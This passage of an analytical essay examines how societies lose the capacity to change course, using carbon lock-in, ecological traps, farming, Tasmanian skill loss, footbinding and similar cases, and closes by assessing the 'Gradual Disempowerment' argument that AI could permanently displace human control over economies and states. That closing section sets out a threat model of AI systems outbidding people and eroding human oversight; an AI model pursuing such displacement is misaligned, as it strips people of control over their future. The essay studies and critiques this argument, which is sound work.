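A tax on the damage would correct this, but the existing system makes such a tax harder to pass. The company can spend some of its profits on opposing it. Mining towns depend on the wages, the treasury may depend on the revenue, and regulators have built their rules and expertise around large power stations. Each group protects its own income or way of working, and together they make it harder to move away from coal, even if none of them wants the climate to warm or coal to last forever.

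*Evolution of the polycrisis* (Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues, 2023), a survey of global traps, concludes that sunk costs in fossil fuel infrastructure are delaying action on climate change. It describes the trend as mixed, because renewable energy has attracted large investments and become cheaper while investment in fossil fuels has continued. The progress in renewables suggests that people can still devise an alternative. The obstacles are the cost of replacing old equipment and the difficulty of overcoming opposition from those who would pay for it. The replacement cost falls as fossil fuel power stations wear out, unless companies keep building new ones. However, switching late does not undo the damage, because warming lags behind emissions.

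The same pattern could affect the institutions that people rely on for new ideas. Mabrok (2026) argues in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* that science tends to get stuck with its existing methods. Doctoral students spend years learning them, reviewers trained in them judge new papers, and funders prefer projects that can show early results. If this is right, a society could lose some of its response generation even while its laboratories did more research. But the argument rests largely on an analogy with computer programs that search for the lowest point of a landscape, and nobody can measure how far present science is from the best possible theory. A field can also get unstuck, as one of Mabrok's own examples shows. British mathematicians dismissed an early theory of how wings produce lift but eventually accepted the German version because it worked well enough.

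### Too much control or too little connection

In the theories discussed so far, people mostly know of a better path but can't reach it. Carpenter and Brock instead model traps in which people lack the ability to adapt. In a *rigidity trap*, strong controls reinforce one another and leave too little flexibility to adapt. In a *poverty trap*, connections are too loose for people to bring ideas and resources together to solve a problem.

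Suppose a board in one valley tells every farmer what to plant and when to water, and fines anyone who does otherwise. Harvests are good for years, but nobody tries a salt-tolerant grain, so nobody has one when the salt arrives. This valley has lost the ability to devise a response. A second valley has no board, but it also has no roads or banks. One farmer finds a salt-tolerant grain, but most of her neighbours never hear of it, and she can't borrow the money to grow seed for the rest. People in this valley can devise a response but can't agree on it or carry it out.

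The two traps call for opposite remedies. More supervision might help the second valley, but in the model too much control further erodes the first valley's adaptive capacity and raises the risk of a catastrophic breakdown. The first valley may therefore look safer until it fails. Shocks can be useful in a poverty trap because they produce bursts of adaptive capacity, and sometimes one lasts long enough to pull the system out. For example, a drought might lead scattered farmers to form a committee to dig a reservoir, and the committee might still be meeting ten years later to share out seed.

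Economists often use "poverty trap" more narrowly, for households that stay poor because they can't save enough to invest in anything better. A loan may be enough to free such a household, so its problem is a lack of money rather than a lost ability to change course. In a poverty trap of the kind Carpenter and Brock describe, a loan would help only if people could organise well enough to use it.

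We can't tell from their general model which real places are in either trap. Ecologists have closely studied one case, the farming region of Western Australia. Settlers cleared its deep-rooted native plants to grow wheat and pasture, which take up less of the rain. More rain therefore sinks into the ground and raises the water table, which brings up salt from deep in the soil. In 2004, Helen Allison and Richard Hobbs analysed the region's history and described it as being in a "lock-in trap". Its parts were tightly connected and it recovered from disturbances, but it had little potential for change. A long series of policies had not stopped the land from degrading.

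These farmers have lost less than the ones in the imaginary valley. They know why the salt is rising and that deep-rooted plants can lower the water table. But trees usually earn less than wheat and take years to have an effect, and a farmer who plants them alone may still suffer from water that seeps in from the neighbours' fields. Cost and the difficulty of coordinating explain much of why farmers don't plant them, so paying all the farmers in a catchment to plant together might work. It would come too late where salt has already ruined the soil, or where so many families have left that nobody is left to plant.

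### Fourteen traps for the whole world

Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues looked for global traps. They borrow the idea of an *evolutionary trap* from biology, in which an animal's instincts lead it to harm itself when its surroundings change, as when a seabird eats plastic because it resembles food. In the human version, a practice that began as a useful adaptation has become, or may become, harmful on a global scale. They call these *Anthropocene traps*, after the proposed name for the age in which people have become a dominant influence on the planet.

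They think such traps develop in four phases, and use antibiotics as an example. People discover a useful drug (*initiation*). Hospitals and farms come to depend on it, and switch to new classes of drug as the old ones fail (*scaling*). Resistant bacteria spread between countries while poor monitoring hides the problem (*masking*). Finally, some infections resist every drug, but medicine can no longer do without antibiotics (*trapping*). The trap is a continuing race that people can't easily escape, rather than a fixed state, because bacteria keep evolving and researchers keep looking for new drugs.

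The list came from exercises at the Stockholm Resilience Centre between 2020 and 2022. In a questionnaire, 28 respondents named 61 important global processes, and seminars introduced participants to evolutionary theory. Ten of the paper's authors then proposed traps in writing, and participants in two workshops, one of eight people and one of fourteen, narrowed these to a final list. A trap qualified if it had evolved from something useful, harmed or could plausibly harm human wellbeing worldwide, and had a mechanism that made it harder to escape. Three authors rated how far each trap had developed and how it affected each of the others, with help from the rest of the group where they disagreed.

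The result was five global traps, such as overshooting ecological limits, five technological ones, such as nuclear weapons, and four "structural" ones, such as short-term thinking. The paper reports that twelve of the fourteen could be in the trapping phase, the final one, and that ten are growing. Four of those twelve might only have reached the masking phase, so eight are clearly in the trapping phase. Of the 182 possible effects of one trap on another, the paper counts 83 as making the other trap worse and 6 as easing it. These add up to 89, although the paper gives the total as 87.

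How the numbers were produced matters more than the small discrepancy. Much the same group of people proposed, selected and rated the traps, and every trap needed a trapping mechanism to get on the list, so it is not very surprising that they found most of them to be in the trapping phase. They also had no comparison group of practices that once looked like traps but that people later abandoned. Some of the ratings have good independent evidence behind them, including research that attributes more than a million extra deaths to antibiotic resistance. Others have much weaker support. For example, the evidence of growing reliance on autonomous technology is largely rising investment and new products, which show that people are adopting it but not that they would be unable to stop. The paper describes itself as a first step and invites scrutiny. It provides a carefully organised list of possible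 traps, but its percentages shouldn't be read as measurements of how trapped humanity is.

Its account of how people might escape is closer to response capacity. In biology, *evolvability* is an organism's ability to evolve in response to new circumstances. Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues apply the term to societies and list five abilities: recognising traps and setting goals for leaving them, measuring progress and looking ahead, reorganising and innovating, preparing for surprises, and handling conflict. Most of these correspond to noticing, devising, agreeing and acting. Preparing for surprises is a useful addition, which requires a society to keep variety and spare capacity it does not currently need, as the valley would have done if someone had kept planting a field of the old grain.

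### Competition that nobody can opt out of

Competition can force a whole population to change even when its members would rather not. The main historical example in Assadi's work on evolutionary futures is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from each piece of land than hunter-gatherers, so their numbers grew, and they tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because no one chose it for humanity.

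This differs from Arthur's island, where a single well-organised change would be enough. Once all the drivers had moved to the other side of the road, none would want to move back. But if all the farmers had gone back to hunting and gathering, the first group to plant grain again would have outgrown its neighbours, so the better arrangement would not have lasted without someone to enforce it. The temporary tax that Leonardos and colleagues use to dislodge a wasteful technology works because their model, like the island, makes the better option stable once enough people have adopted it. The tax depends on that stability, so it would not end an arms race.

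Assadi describes three conditions under which people could avoid having competition choose their future.

A world government could ban practices that give their users an advantage but make the world worse. No world government has ever existed, and one would have to last to keep such bans in place. Even a million years is only a tiny fraction of the time that the Earth can still support life.

*Strong coordination* among many actors could do the same without a central authority. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, prevented overfishing by limiting licences and dividing the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, moved along by one each day, and enforced the rules themselves. States find this harder, partly because they hide their strengths and partly because they can't bind themselves to keep an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that one of them would have a 60 per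 cent chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed land accordingly, but the stronger country might use its share to grow stronger and then demand the rest. Countries might deposit money that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build machines to enforce it, but they would have to trust the machines. In a 2015 programming contest, the winner wrote innocent-looking software for inspecting nuclear warheads that could be made to accept an object containing very little fissile material.

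*A strong advantage for defence* would let people ignore their rivals. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers could not yet cross the ocean to reach them.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

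Someone who puts these chances at 70, 60 and 50 per cent, for example, should think an evolutionary future at least 21 per cent likely. The figure is a minimum because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. The calculation assumes that humanity neither dies out nor loses power to uncontrolled AI first.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that competition always wins eventually unless something stops it. Many uncompetitive practices survive today. Assadi's example is that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and would make their economies more competitive. He suggests that this freedom from competitive pressure may be temporary. Most people now live well above subsistence and can tolerate inefficiency, and technology changes too quickly for competition to eliminate the practices that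 suit it badly. If growth and invention eventually slowed, both protections would weaken. He acknowledges that nearly all of this is very speculative. The history of farming shows that competition can lead humanity to an outcome it would probably not have chosen, but not how often to expect this.

### Cost, coordination or capacity

It helps to sort these cases by what would let people change course. If enough money would, they face a *switching cost*. If money would not, but an agreement they could all trust would, the problem is a *coordination failure*. If neither would help because people could not recognise, devise or carry out a better course, they have truly lost the capacity to change.

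| Theory | Main obstacle | What would remove it | How people could also lose capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing technologies | Coordination failure | A joint switch, which then holds by itself | Nobody tests or develops the alternative |
| Carbon lock-in | Switching cost | Cheaper replacements, and compensation for those who lose | Those who profit gain control over the decision to change |
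| Rigidity trap | Loss of capacity to devise | Freedom to experiment | It has already happened |
| Poverty trap (Carpenter and Brock) | Loss of capacity to agree and act | Connections, along with resources to use them | It has already happened |
| Competition | Coordination failure | Lasting enforcement, or protection from rivals | Selection removes the people, skills or values that would have favoured another path |

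Only the rigidity and poverty traps involve lost capacity from the start. In the others, a population can often still change course. Chinese families, for example, gave up binding their daughters' feet once they found a way to stop together. But a population can lose this ability over time. A country that keeps its coal stations because they are cheap to run can replace them later, but it will lose the ability to do so if it also stops training people who could build the replacements.

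Competition can lock a population in most thoroughly, because it may change the people who would have to choose a different course. Assadi points out that if competition changes what people value, those who later get to choose the future freely will already want what competition favoured. Competition can also remove the alternative. In the Stone Age, every band of hunter-gatherers had the skills to keep living as it did, but the bands had no way to make a worldwide agreement. By the time anyone could imagine such an agreement, there were far too many people to live by hunting and gathering.

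## Historical and biological cases

Every human population once knew how to live by hunting and gathering, and those that turned to farming lost that way of life. Writers on lost abilities also cite skills that vanished from Tasmania and north-west Greenland, and island animals that no longer flee from predators. In contrast, Chinese families kept up the harmful custom of footbinding for centuries, then abandoned it within a few decades. For each case we can ask what the path was, which part of response capacity disappeared, whether anyone intended it, how strong the evidence is, and how the path ended.

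### The turn to farming

Suppose a valley can feed 100 foragers or 2,000 farmers. If its 100 people take up farming and their numbers grow by 1 per cent a year, they reach 2,000 in about 300 years. They may all still know how to hunt and which roots to dig up, but if they went back to foraging, 1,900 of them would have nothing to eat. They can notice that farming is making them ill, and they don't need to invent an alternative, but they have lost the means to act.

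A farming population with enough room can sometimes go back to foraging. The ancestors of the Moriori were Polynesian farmers who settled the cold Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, where their tropical crops would not grow. They were able to become foragers because the islands had plenty of food and few people. Most farming populations had too little room to do the same, though nobody planned this. Each family that cleared another field wanted more food for itself, but its extra children made it a little harder for everyone's descendants to go back.

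It is less clear how much worse off farming left people. Most of the evidence comes from skeletons. Illness or hunger in childhood can leave grooves in tooth enamel, anaemia can make parts of the skull porous, and some infections scar the bones. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, where people came to depend on maize around AD 1150, farmers had nearly 50 per cent more enamel defects than the foragers before them, about four times as much porous bone and about three times as many signs of infection. In 1984, the anthropologists Mark Cohen and George Armelagos published studies from many parts of the world, most of which found a similar decline in health.

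In 1992, James Wood and three colleagues argued that skeletons scarred by disease could be a sign of better health rather than worse, a problem they called the *osteological paradox*. Many diseases mark bone only if the patient survives for weeks or months. Suppose a severe infection strikes 100 children in each of two villages. In the first, 70 die within days and 30 survive with scarred bones. In the second, 20 die and 80 survive with scars. An archaeologist would find more than twice as many scarred skeletons in the second village and might conclude that it was the sicker one. Population growth causes another error. A village with many births has many young children, so its cemetery contains many children's graves even if each child's chance of survival is no worse than elsewhere.

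This argument shows that early farmers' bones are hard to interpret, not that the farmers were healthy. Adult height avoids some of these problems, but farmers who moved into a region might have been shorter than its foragers for genetic reasons. The dispute affects estimates of how much harm farming did, but it has little bearing on how hard farming was to give up. That depended mainly on how many people the land could feed by farming and by foraging.

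Humanity has never left this path. But over the last two centuries, better harvests, sanitation and medicine have removed much of the harm for most people, without outside help. A population can therefore escape much of the damage a path causes while staying on it, although in this case it took roughly ten thousand years.

### Skills that disappeared from Tasmania

People first walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas covered the land bridge and cut the Tasmanians off. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that they slowly lost some of their most useful skills because of this isolation. By his account, they had about 24 kinds of tool when Europeans arrived. Aboriginal people on the mainland, 200 kilometres away, had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, nets and sewn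 bark canoes.

Henrich assumes that Tasmanians were as intelligent as anyone else. He argues that some skills are so hard to learn that most learners end up worse than the person they copy, though a few do better through luck or experiment. In a large population, someone will probably surpass the best craftsman of the previous generation, and the next generation can copy that person. In a small population, there may be nobody who does, and the losses accumulate over generations.

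In the model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled of N people. Skill varies in such a way that the best of N people is expected to exceed the average by β ln N, where β measures how much people's attempts differ. A copy falls short of the original by α − εβ on average, where α measures how hard the skill is to copy and ε is a constant of about 0.577. The population's average skill, z, therefore changes each generation by

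Δz = β ln N − (α − εβ)

Skill improves if N is above a threshold, N* = e^(α/β − ε), and declines if N is below it.

Henrich estimates that about 4,000 people lived in Tasmania. If men and women had separate crafts, and we leave out children and adults too old to learn a new craft, about 800 people could learn from one another in any one craft. The table compares this group with an imaginary pool of 4,000 learners, using made-up values for two skills.

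| Skill | Threshold N* | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier (α = 6, β = 1) | 227 | +2.9 | +1.3 |
| Harder (α = 8, β = 1) | 1,674 | +0.9 | −0.7 |

When the pool of learners shrinks, the harder skill starts to decline while the easier one keeps improving, though more slowly. That continued improvement fits the record of Tasmanian stone tools, which became smaller and finer during the isolation. The decline ends when people settle for something simpler, such as a one-piece spear instead of a barbed one. An inventive person might still occasionally make a good barbed spear, but the copies would get worse again. On this account, Tasmanians could still notice problems and devise solutions, but without anyone intending it, they had lost the ability to keep a difficult solution in use after its inventor died.

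The best evidence of a loss comes from bone tools. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from the last 3,500 years. Fish bones also disappear from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, although fish may once have supplied a fifth of the meat people ate. But one critic, Bassett, suggests that these bones came from the stomachs of seals. If so, Tasmanians may never have had fishing skills.

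Others think that Tasmanians gave up tools and clothes they no longer needed. For example, grease and ochre might protect skin from cold better than furs. Henrich replies that people in Tierra del Fuego lived on similar food in a colder climate, and used nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing as well as grease. Their population was also larger than Tasmania's, and they stayed in contact with larger groups to the north, as his model requires.

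In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) object that bone points are the only artefact we know Tasmanians stopped making. Making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Long after they stopped making bone points, Tasmanians still wove baskets, built waterproof shelters and taught one another songs and dances, all of which seem harder to learn. If Tasmanians lost skills because they had too few learners, they should have lost these first. Henrich describes the canoes that Tasmanians still built as crude rafts that women swam beside and pulled, but his critics call them seaworthy.

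Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that everyone copies the best person. Children in small societies seem to learn many skills from their parents, and if people copy only their parents, or do what most others do, skill no longer depends on population size. In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply that people usually learn from their parents first and later copy others who do better. If they copied the best person only a tenth of the time, skill would change a tenth as fast, but the threshold would stay the same. This result holds only if children lose nothing on average when they copy their parents, which seems optimistic for a skill assumed to be hard to copy.

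Comparisons between societies haven't settled whether population size affects the complexity of tools. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause, such as the risk of food shortages. Two found that larger populations had more complex tools, and six found no such relationship. Henrich and colleagues object that several of the negative studies counted only the members of each group, although neighbouring groups also learn from one another. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) did find richer and more complex toolkits in larger populations, across 40 farming and herding groups. But larger societies also tend to have more specialists, who can spend years on one craft, which might explain the result.

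The answer also depends on how complexity is defined. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) found that population size matters much less if complexity means that a tool's parts depend on one another, rather than that the tool is hard to copy. Henrich and colleagues cite experiments in which larger groups kept or improved skills better. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, however, paper planes flew further over the generations when each person could learn from one earlier maker, but not when they could learn from two or four. Having more planes to study may have overloaded people's memory.

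The loss of bone tools in Tasmania is well established. The wider losses are plausible but disputed, and nobody has confirmed that a small population caused them. Europeans ended the island's isolation and brought new tools, but British colonists took the land from 1803 onwards, and within a few decades violence and disease had killed most Aboriginal Tasmanians. Descendants of the survivors still live in Tasmania.

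### Kayaks and canoes

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a clearer example of a people who regained what they had lost. In the early nineteenth century they numbered perhaps two hundred and had no contact with other Inuit. They had no kayaks, bows or leisters (pronged fishing spears), although their ancestors had made all three. This made it hard for them to hunt caribou or catch Arctic char. In the 1860s, a party of Inuit from Baffin Island reached them after a migration of several years and taught them to make and use these tools again.

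The reason the Polar Inuit lost the skills is less certain. In 2011, Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich blamed an epidemic in the 1820s that killed many of the older people before they could teach the young. But the British explorer John Ross had met the group in 1818 and described it as having no boats. Another possibility is that the climate cooled and the sea stayed frozen for more of the year, so people had little use for kayaks and stopped building them. By the time kayaks would have been useful again, everyone may have forgotten how to build one. Under either explanation, nobody intended the group to lose this ability. The recovery is better documented than the loss, because people who had taken part in the migration later described it to the explorer Knud Rasmussen.

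Henrich mentions similar losses in the Pacific, which the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers described in 1912. The ancestors of the Torres Islanders must have arrived in seaworthy canoes, but their descendants had only bamboo catamarans that were useless for fishing and too flimsy to leave the local islands. People on the neighbouring Banks Islands had also lost the skill of building canoes. By the middle of the nineteenth century, those on the largest island were gradually regaining it, though their canoes were cruder than the old ones and still couldn't make long voyages. Henrich admits that Rivers's evidence is thin, and it's unclear whether the Banks Islanders rediscovered the skill themselves or learned it from visitors.

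### Island animals that stopped being afraid

Animals can't agree on a plan, so for them response capacity means only recognising a danger and reacting in time. Many populations on islands with few predators do this less well than their relatives on the mainland, which biologists call *island tameness*. *How to behave when marooned*, a review of animal behaviour on islands, includes a comparison of 14 species of the kangaroo family in Australia. On islands, they were less wary and spent more time feeding. While there are no predators, natural selection can favour tameness, because an animal that keeps looking up or running away gets less to eat.

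Tameness harms island animals when predators arrive. *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness* cites an estimate that 95 per cent of bird and mammal extinctions since 1500 were on islands. The paper attributes this largely to tameness, which left animals vulnerable to human hunters and the predators people brought with them. However, island species also tend to have small ranges and populations, so we can't tell from the figure how many would have survived if they had been more afraid. The paper also describes an exception, an island population of rattlesnakes that defends itself more readily.

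A native lizard of the Balearic Islands disappeared from the main island of Menorca after people introduced foreign predators. *From tameness to wariness* reports that lizards from three surviving populations responded to the scent of predatory snakes just as they did to an odourless control. They may have lost the ability to recognise snakes by smell, or their ancestors may never have had it, so the missing response does not prove a loss. The same question arises about fishing in Tasmania.

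Island animals' tameness is not always permanent. For *High Antipredatory Efficiency of Insular Lizards*, researchers chased lizards on seven islands and a nearby mainland peninsula. On the islands, 58.2 per cent escaped, compared with 14.4 per cent on the mainland, although the researchers had expected island lizards to be easier to catch. One possible reason is that earlier scientists had collected too many specimens, which would have left behind the lizards that fled soonest. The paper also notes that island lizards can become warier after cats arrive. A population may therefore regain its defences without help, unless predators wipe it out before it can adapt.

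### Footbinding

Chinese families who bound their daughters' feet began when a girl was about six. They bent her smaller toes under the sole and wrapped the foot tightly, day and night, to stop it growing. This was extremely painful for years and often left her unable to walk far. By one estimate, one girl in ten died from it. In 1835, between 50 and 80 per cent of Chinese women had bound feet, depending on the region.

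Many parents who disliked the custom still followed it. Mackie (1996), in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, explains this as a *convention*, a practice that each person follows because others do. If men's families believed that only women with bound feet made respectable wives, parents who spared their daughter risked leaving her unmarried. Suppose marriage without footbinding is worth 3 to each family, marriage with it is worth 2, and failing to marry is worth 0:

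| | Son's family wants a bride with natural feet | Son's family wants a bride with bound feet |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter's family leaves her feet alone | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Daughter's family binds her feet | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both families would prefer to be in the top left, but from the bottom right neither can do better by changing alone. Mackie thinks the custom may have begun with emperors and rich men who wanted to stop their many consorts from running away or having affairs. Lower-ranking families then copied it in the hope of marrying their daughters upwards. If he is right, someone intended to confine women at first. But this origin is speculative, and the custom no longer needed anyone to intend it once every family expected the others to follow it.

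An imperial ban on footbinding in 1665 failed despite severe penalties, and so did another in 1847. In 1874, missionaries founded a society whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise meant that parents could keep the first without ruining their daughters' chances of marriage. If twenty families joined and each had a son and a daughter, all twenty girls could marry within the group. The society therefore needed to persuade only enough families for their children to find suitable partners. A Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the proportion of girls with bound feet fell from 94 per cent in 1899 to zero in 1919.

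Not everyone agrees that marriage kept footbinding going. In *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China*, Brown, Bossen and colleagues (2012) studied 7,314 rural women and found that, contrary to common belief, most had not married into better-off families and footbinding had not generally helped them do so. In *Bound Feet, Young Hands*, Bossen and Gates link the custom to girls' work instead. One woman they interviewed remembered sitting down to spin as soon as her mother had bound her feet. According to *How moral progress happens*, an essay on the end of footbinding, Bossen and Gates found that the odds of footbinding were 2.144 times as high for girls who did handwork for income. A later analysis of mostly the same data found that the odds were only 1.24 times as high for girls who made handicrafts to sell.

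Economic changes might explain some of the decline. If factory thread made home spinning less profitable, parents would have had less reason to keep their daughters sitting indoors. *Some Economics of Foot Binding* (2019) also mentions new schools and jobs for women, and the end in 1905 of the civil service examinations, which had made some husbands far more desirable than others. These explanations don't rule out Mackie's. The woman who remembered spinning also remembered her mother saying that nobody would want a girl with big feet, and a belief about marriage can keep a convention going whether or not it is true. It is hard to tell how much the pledges achieved, because the economy was changing at the same time. Bossen and Gates report that the custom survived into the 1930s in some places.

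On any of these accounts, the population could still change course. Parents could see that their daughters were in pain, and they needed no lost skill or expensive equipment to stop binding the girls' feet. The difficulty was agreeing to stop together, which they managed to do. This could not undo the harm to women whose feet were already bound, because unwrapping the cloth did not restore the bones.

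### Did recovery have to come from outside?

| Case | What people or animals could no longer do | Did anyone intend it? | Strength of the evidence | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn to farming | Feed themselves by foraging (act) | No | Strong for the loss, disputed for the harm to health | It hasn't, though much of the harm has eased |
| Tasmania | Keep difficult skills in use (act) | No | Strong for bone tools, disputed for other skills and for the cause | Colonists ended the isolation and destroyed much of the society |
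| Polar Inuit | Make kayaks, bows and leisters (act) | No | Good for the recovery, weaker for the cause of the loss | Other Inuit taught them again |
| Island animals | Recognise predators or flee in time (notice and act) | No | Good for some species, with exceptions | Extinction in some cases, renewed wariness in others |
| Footbinding | Stop together, until they found a way (agree) | Perhaps at first, but not later | Strong for the end, disputed for the cause | Families gave it up as pledges spread and the economy changed |

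The case of the Polar Inuit suggests the general hypothesis that a population that has really lost the ability to change course usually recovers only with outside help. Henrich's model gives a reason to expect this. Visitors bring skills that people can copy immediately, and regular contact enlarges the pool of learners, which may lift it above the threshold again. *Greater than the sum of its parts*, which models contact between populations, adds that people can combine their own inventions with those of newcomers into ones that neither group had.

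But only one of the five cases clearly fits. Europeans also reached Tasmania from outside, and their arrival was a catastrophe. For island animals, outsiders are usually the danger, and some lizards seem to have regained their wariness without help. Humanity relieved much of the harm of farming by itself. Footbinding is harder to classify. Chinese families could still abandon the custom, but missionaries introduced the pledge, an idea they borrowed from American campaigners against alcohol. Chinese scholars had condemned footbinding throughout the nineteenth century without finding a method that worked, so outsiders may have helped devise a remedy that Chinese parents could carry out themselves.

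The hypothesis can also become circular, in the same way as explaining a society's failure by its lack of capacity to respond. If we say a population has lost its capacity only when it can't recover on its own, no case could count against the hypothesis. The Banks Islanders would be a useful test, because they had forgotten how to build canoes and were learning again, but we don't know who taught them.

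These cases are a poor sample for another reason. Researchers chose them because something striking had happened, and most involve small, isolated groups. If a village forgot how to make nets and reinvented them forty years later, archaeologists would probably never notice. Groups that lost an essential skill and died out may also have left no record. Missing the unaided recoveries makes outside help look more necessary than it is, while missing the groups that died out makes recovery of any kind look more common than it is. With so few cases, we can't tell which effect is larger.

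Neighbours arriving by sledge brought the missing skills back to Greenland, but a worldwide lock-in could last longer because there would be no outside group to do this. However, humanity has billions of potential learners, compared with two hundred people in the Greenland case, and keeps much of its knowledge in writing, so it probably wouldn't lose a skill because there were too few people to learn from. It could still lose one because everybody had stopped practising it, as may have happened with the kayak when the sea froze.

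## The argument that AI could gradually disempower people

The Polar Inuit still had a use for kayaks when they no longer knew how to build them. People can also lose influence while keeping all their skills, if nobody needs those skills any more. The owner of the metalworks, for example, can ignore a threat to strike once he can bring in workers from elsewhere. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could put almost everyone in the position of his workers. We can condense their case into five premises:

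1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on human labour and thought.
2. AI will increasingly replace that labour and thought.
3. People's explicit means of control, such as voting, spending and striking, will weaken as a result.
4. Economy, culture and state affect one another, so a failure in one will worsen failures in the others.
5. Beyond some point, people will be unable to regain their influence.

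According to this argument, humanity could permanently lose control of its future, which would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. This loss could take two forms. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to get land, energy or food because AI systems outbid them.

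Under premises 1 and 2, people lose bargaining power but not necessarily response capacity. Citizens whose work nobody needs could still notice that things were going badly, vote for something else and have officials carry it out. Under premise 3, they lose the ability to act because their votes and money no longer influence institutions. Under premise 4, people who get their news, advice and company from AI systems may also find it harder to notice a problem or agree on a remedy. Under premise 5, the loss becomes permanent.

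This could happen without hostile AI or a plotting elite. A company automates its management because its competitors have, a ministry does the same because other countries have, and a lonely person confides in an AI companion because it is always patient. Each system may do exactly what its user asks. This would be lock-in by structure, because removing any one company or minister would not change the overall direction.

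### Whether institutions serve people because they need them

Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee to show why an economy that depends on people's work and spending tends to produce what people want. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply the coffee to earn money, and the customer can afford it because someone pays her for her own work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour has received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century.

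States and cultures depend on people too. A state needs them to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, and even a dictator needs police who will obey him. An ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with them, which limits how harmful ideologies can become.

However, dependence has never guaranteed good treatment. Slave owners needed their slaves' labour and took it by force. Yet governments spend heavily on pensioners, who do little paid work. Laws, moral beliefs and the distribution of force may therefore matter as much as usefulness. Kulveit and colleagues can accept most of this, because they claim only that dependence sets limits. Societies that relied on people have often been cruel, but they left people some influence and tended to collapse if they couldn't meet basic needs. Pensioners can vote, and the workers the state relies on expect to grow old themselves.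 No rich state has ever been able to do without its people's work, so we don't know how long a state would stay generous if it no longer needed that work.

*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the EA Forum, objects that the argument assumes institutions already serve people well enough to have working feedback that corrects them. If they don't, people have less to lose, and policies meant to preserve today's controls might preserve very little. Kulveit and colleagues say only that present institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want. If even this is too generous, the argument needs a weaker premise, but the influence people still have would be no safer.

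### What oil states show

The closest existing thing to a state that doesn't need its citizens' work is a *rentier state*, which gets most of its income from a source such as oil rather than from taxing its people. Kulveit and colleagues note that such states can act more independently of their citizens. People who pay little tax take less part in politics, and rulers can use the oil money to keep the army and leading families loyal. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI, predicts that governments that get their income from AI will lose interest in their citizens in the same way.

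The paper also claims that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This isn't credible for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries. The mistake matters because the Gulf monarchies suggest that citizens can live comfortably with very little political power. Their situation looks more like relative disempowerment than absolute disempowerment.

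Scholars also dispute the *resource curse*, the idea that natural wealth tends to make countries poorer or less democratic. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that states relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that oil wealth had not generally made them more authoritarian. The effect of oil may depend partly on the institutions a country has before the money arrives. Norway was a well-established democracy when it found oil and has remained one. If Norway's experience with oil is a good guide to AI, a democracy might survive the automation of its economy.

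Oil states also still need some people. Strikes by oil workers in Iran in 1978 helped to bring down the Shah, and every army so far has needed soldiers. Rentier states provide some disputed evidence that governments respond less to citizens they need less, but this evidence doesn't show how a government would behave if it needed nobody.

### Whether AI would replace people

Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved on to others. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to decide what to calculate. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could be different because it could eventually make that decision too, and do whatever new jobs people might move into. This forecast about AI's abilities and costs could be wrong. Even if it is right, patients may prefer a human nurse, and the law may require a human judge.

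Kulveit and colleagues reply that competition would make such exceptions hard to keep. A company that has people check every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Employers must also pay people a minimum wage and make social security contributions for them, but face few equivalent costs for AI systems. Expectations could speed up automation. If students expect AI to do most accounting in ten years, fewer will train as accountants, and firms will then have more reason to automate.

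People may lose influence over their work before they lose the work itself. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI assistants can disempower their users, predicts that people will compete first with teams of humans and AI systems, and only later with AI systems acting alone. If the teams that leave the most judgement to AI are also the most efficient, they could drive out the others.

Wages may keep rising until shortly before workers lose their bargaining power, so a worker who looked only at her pay would think that automation was going well. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise during the early years of automation, then collapse before machines can do every task.

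### Capital and redistribution

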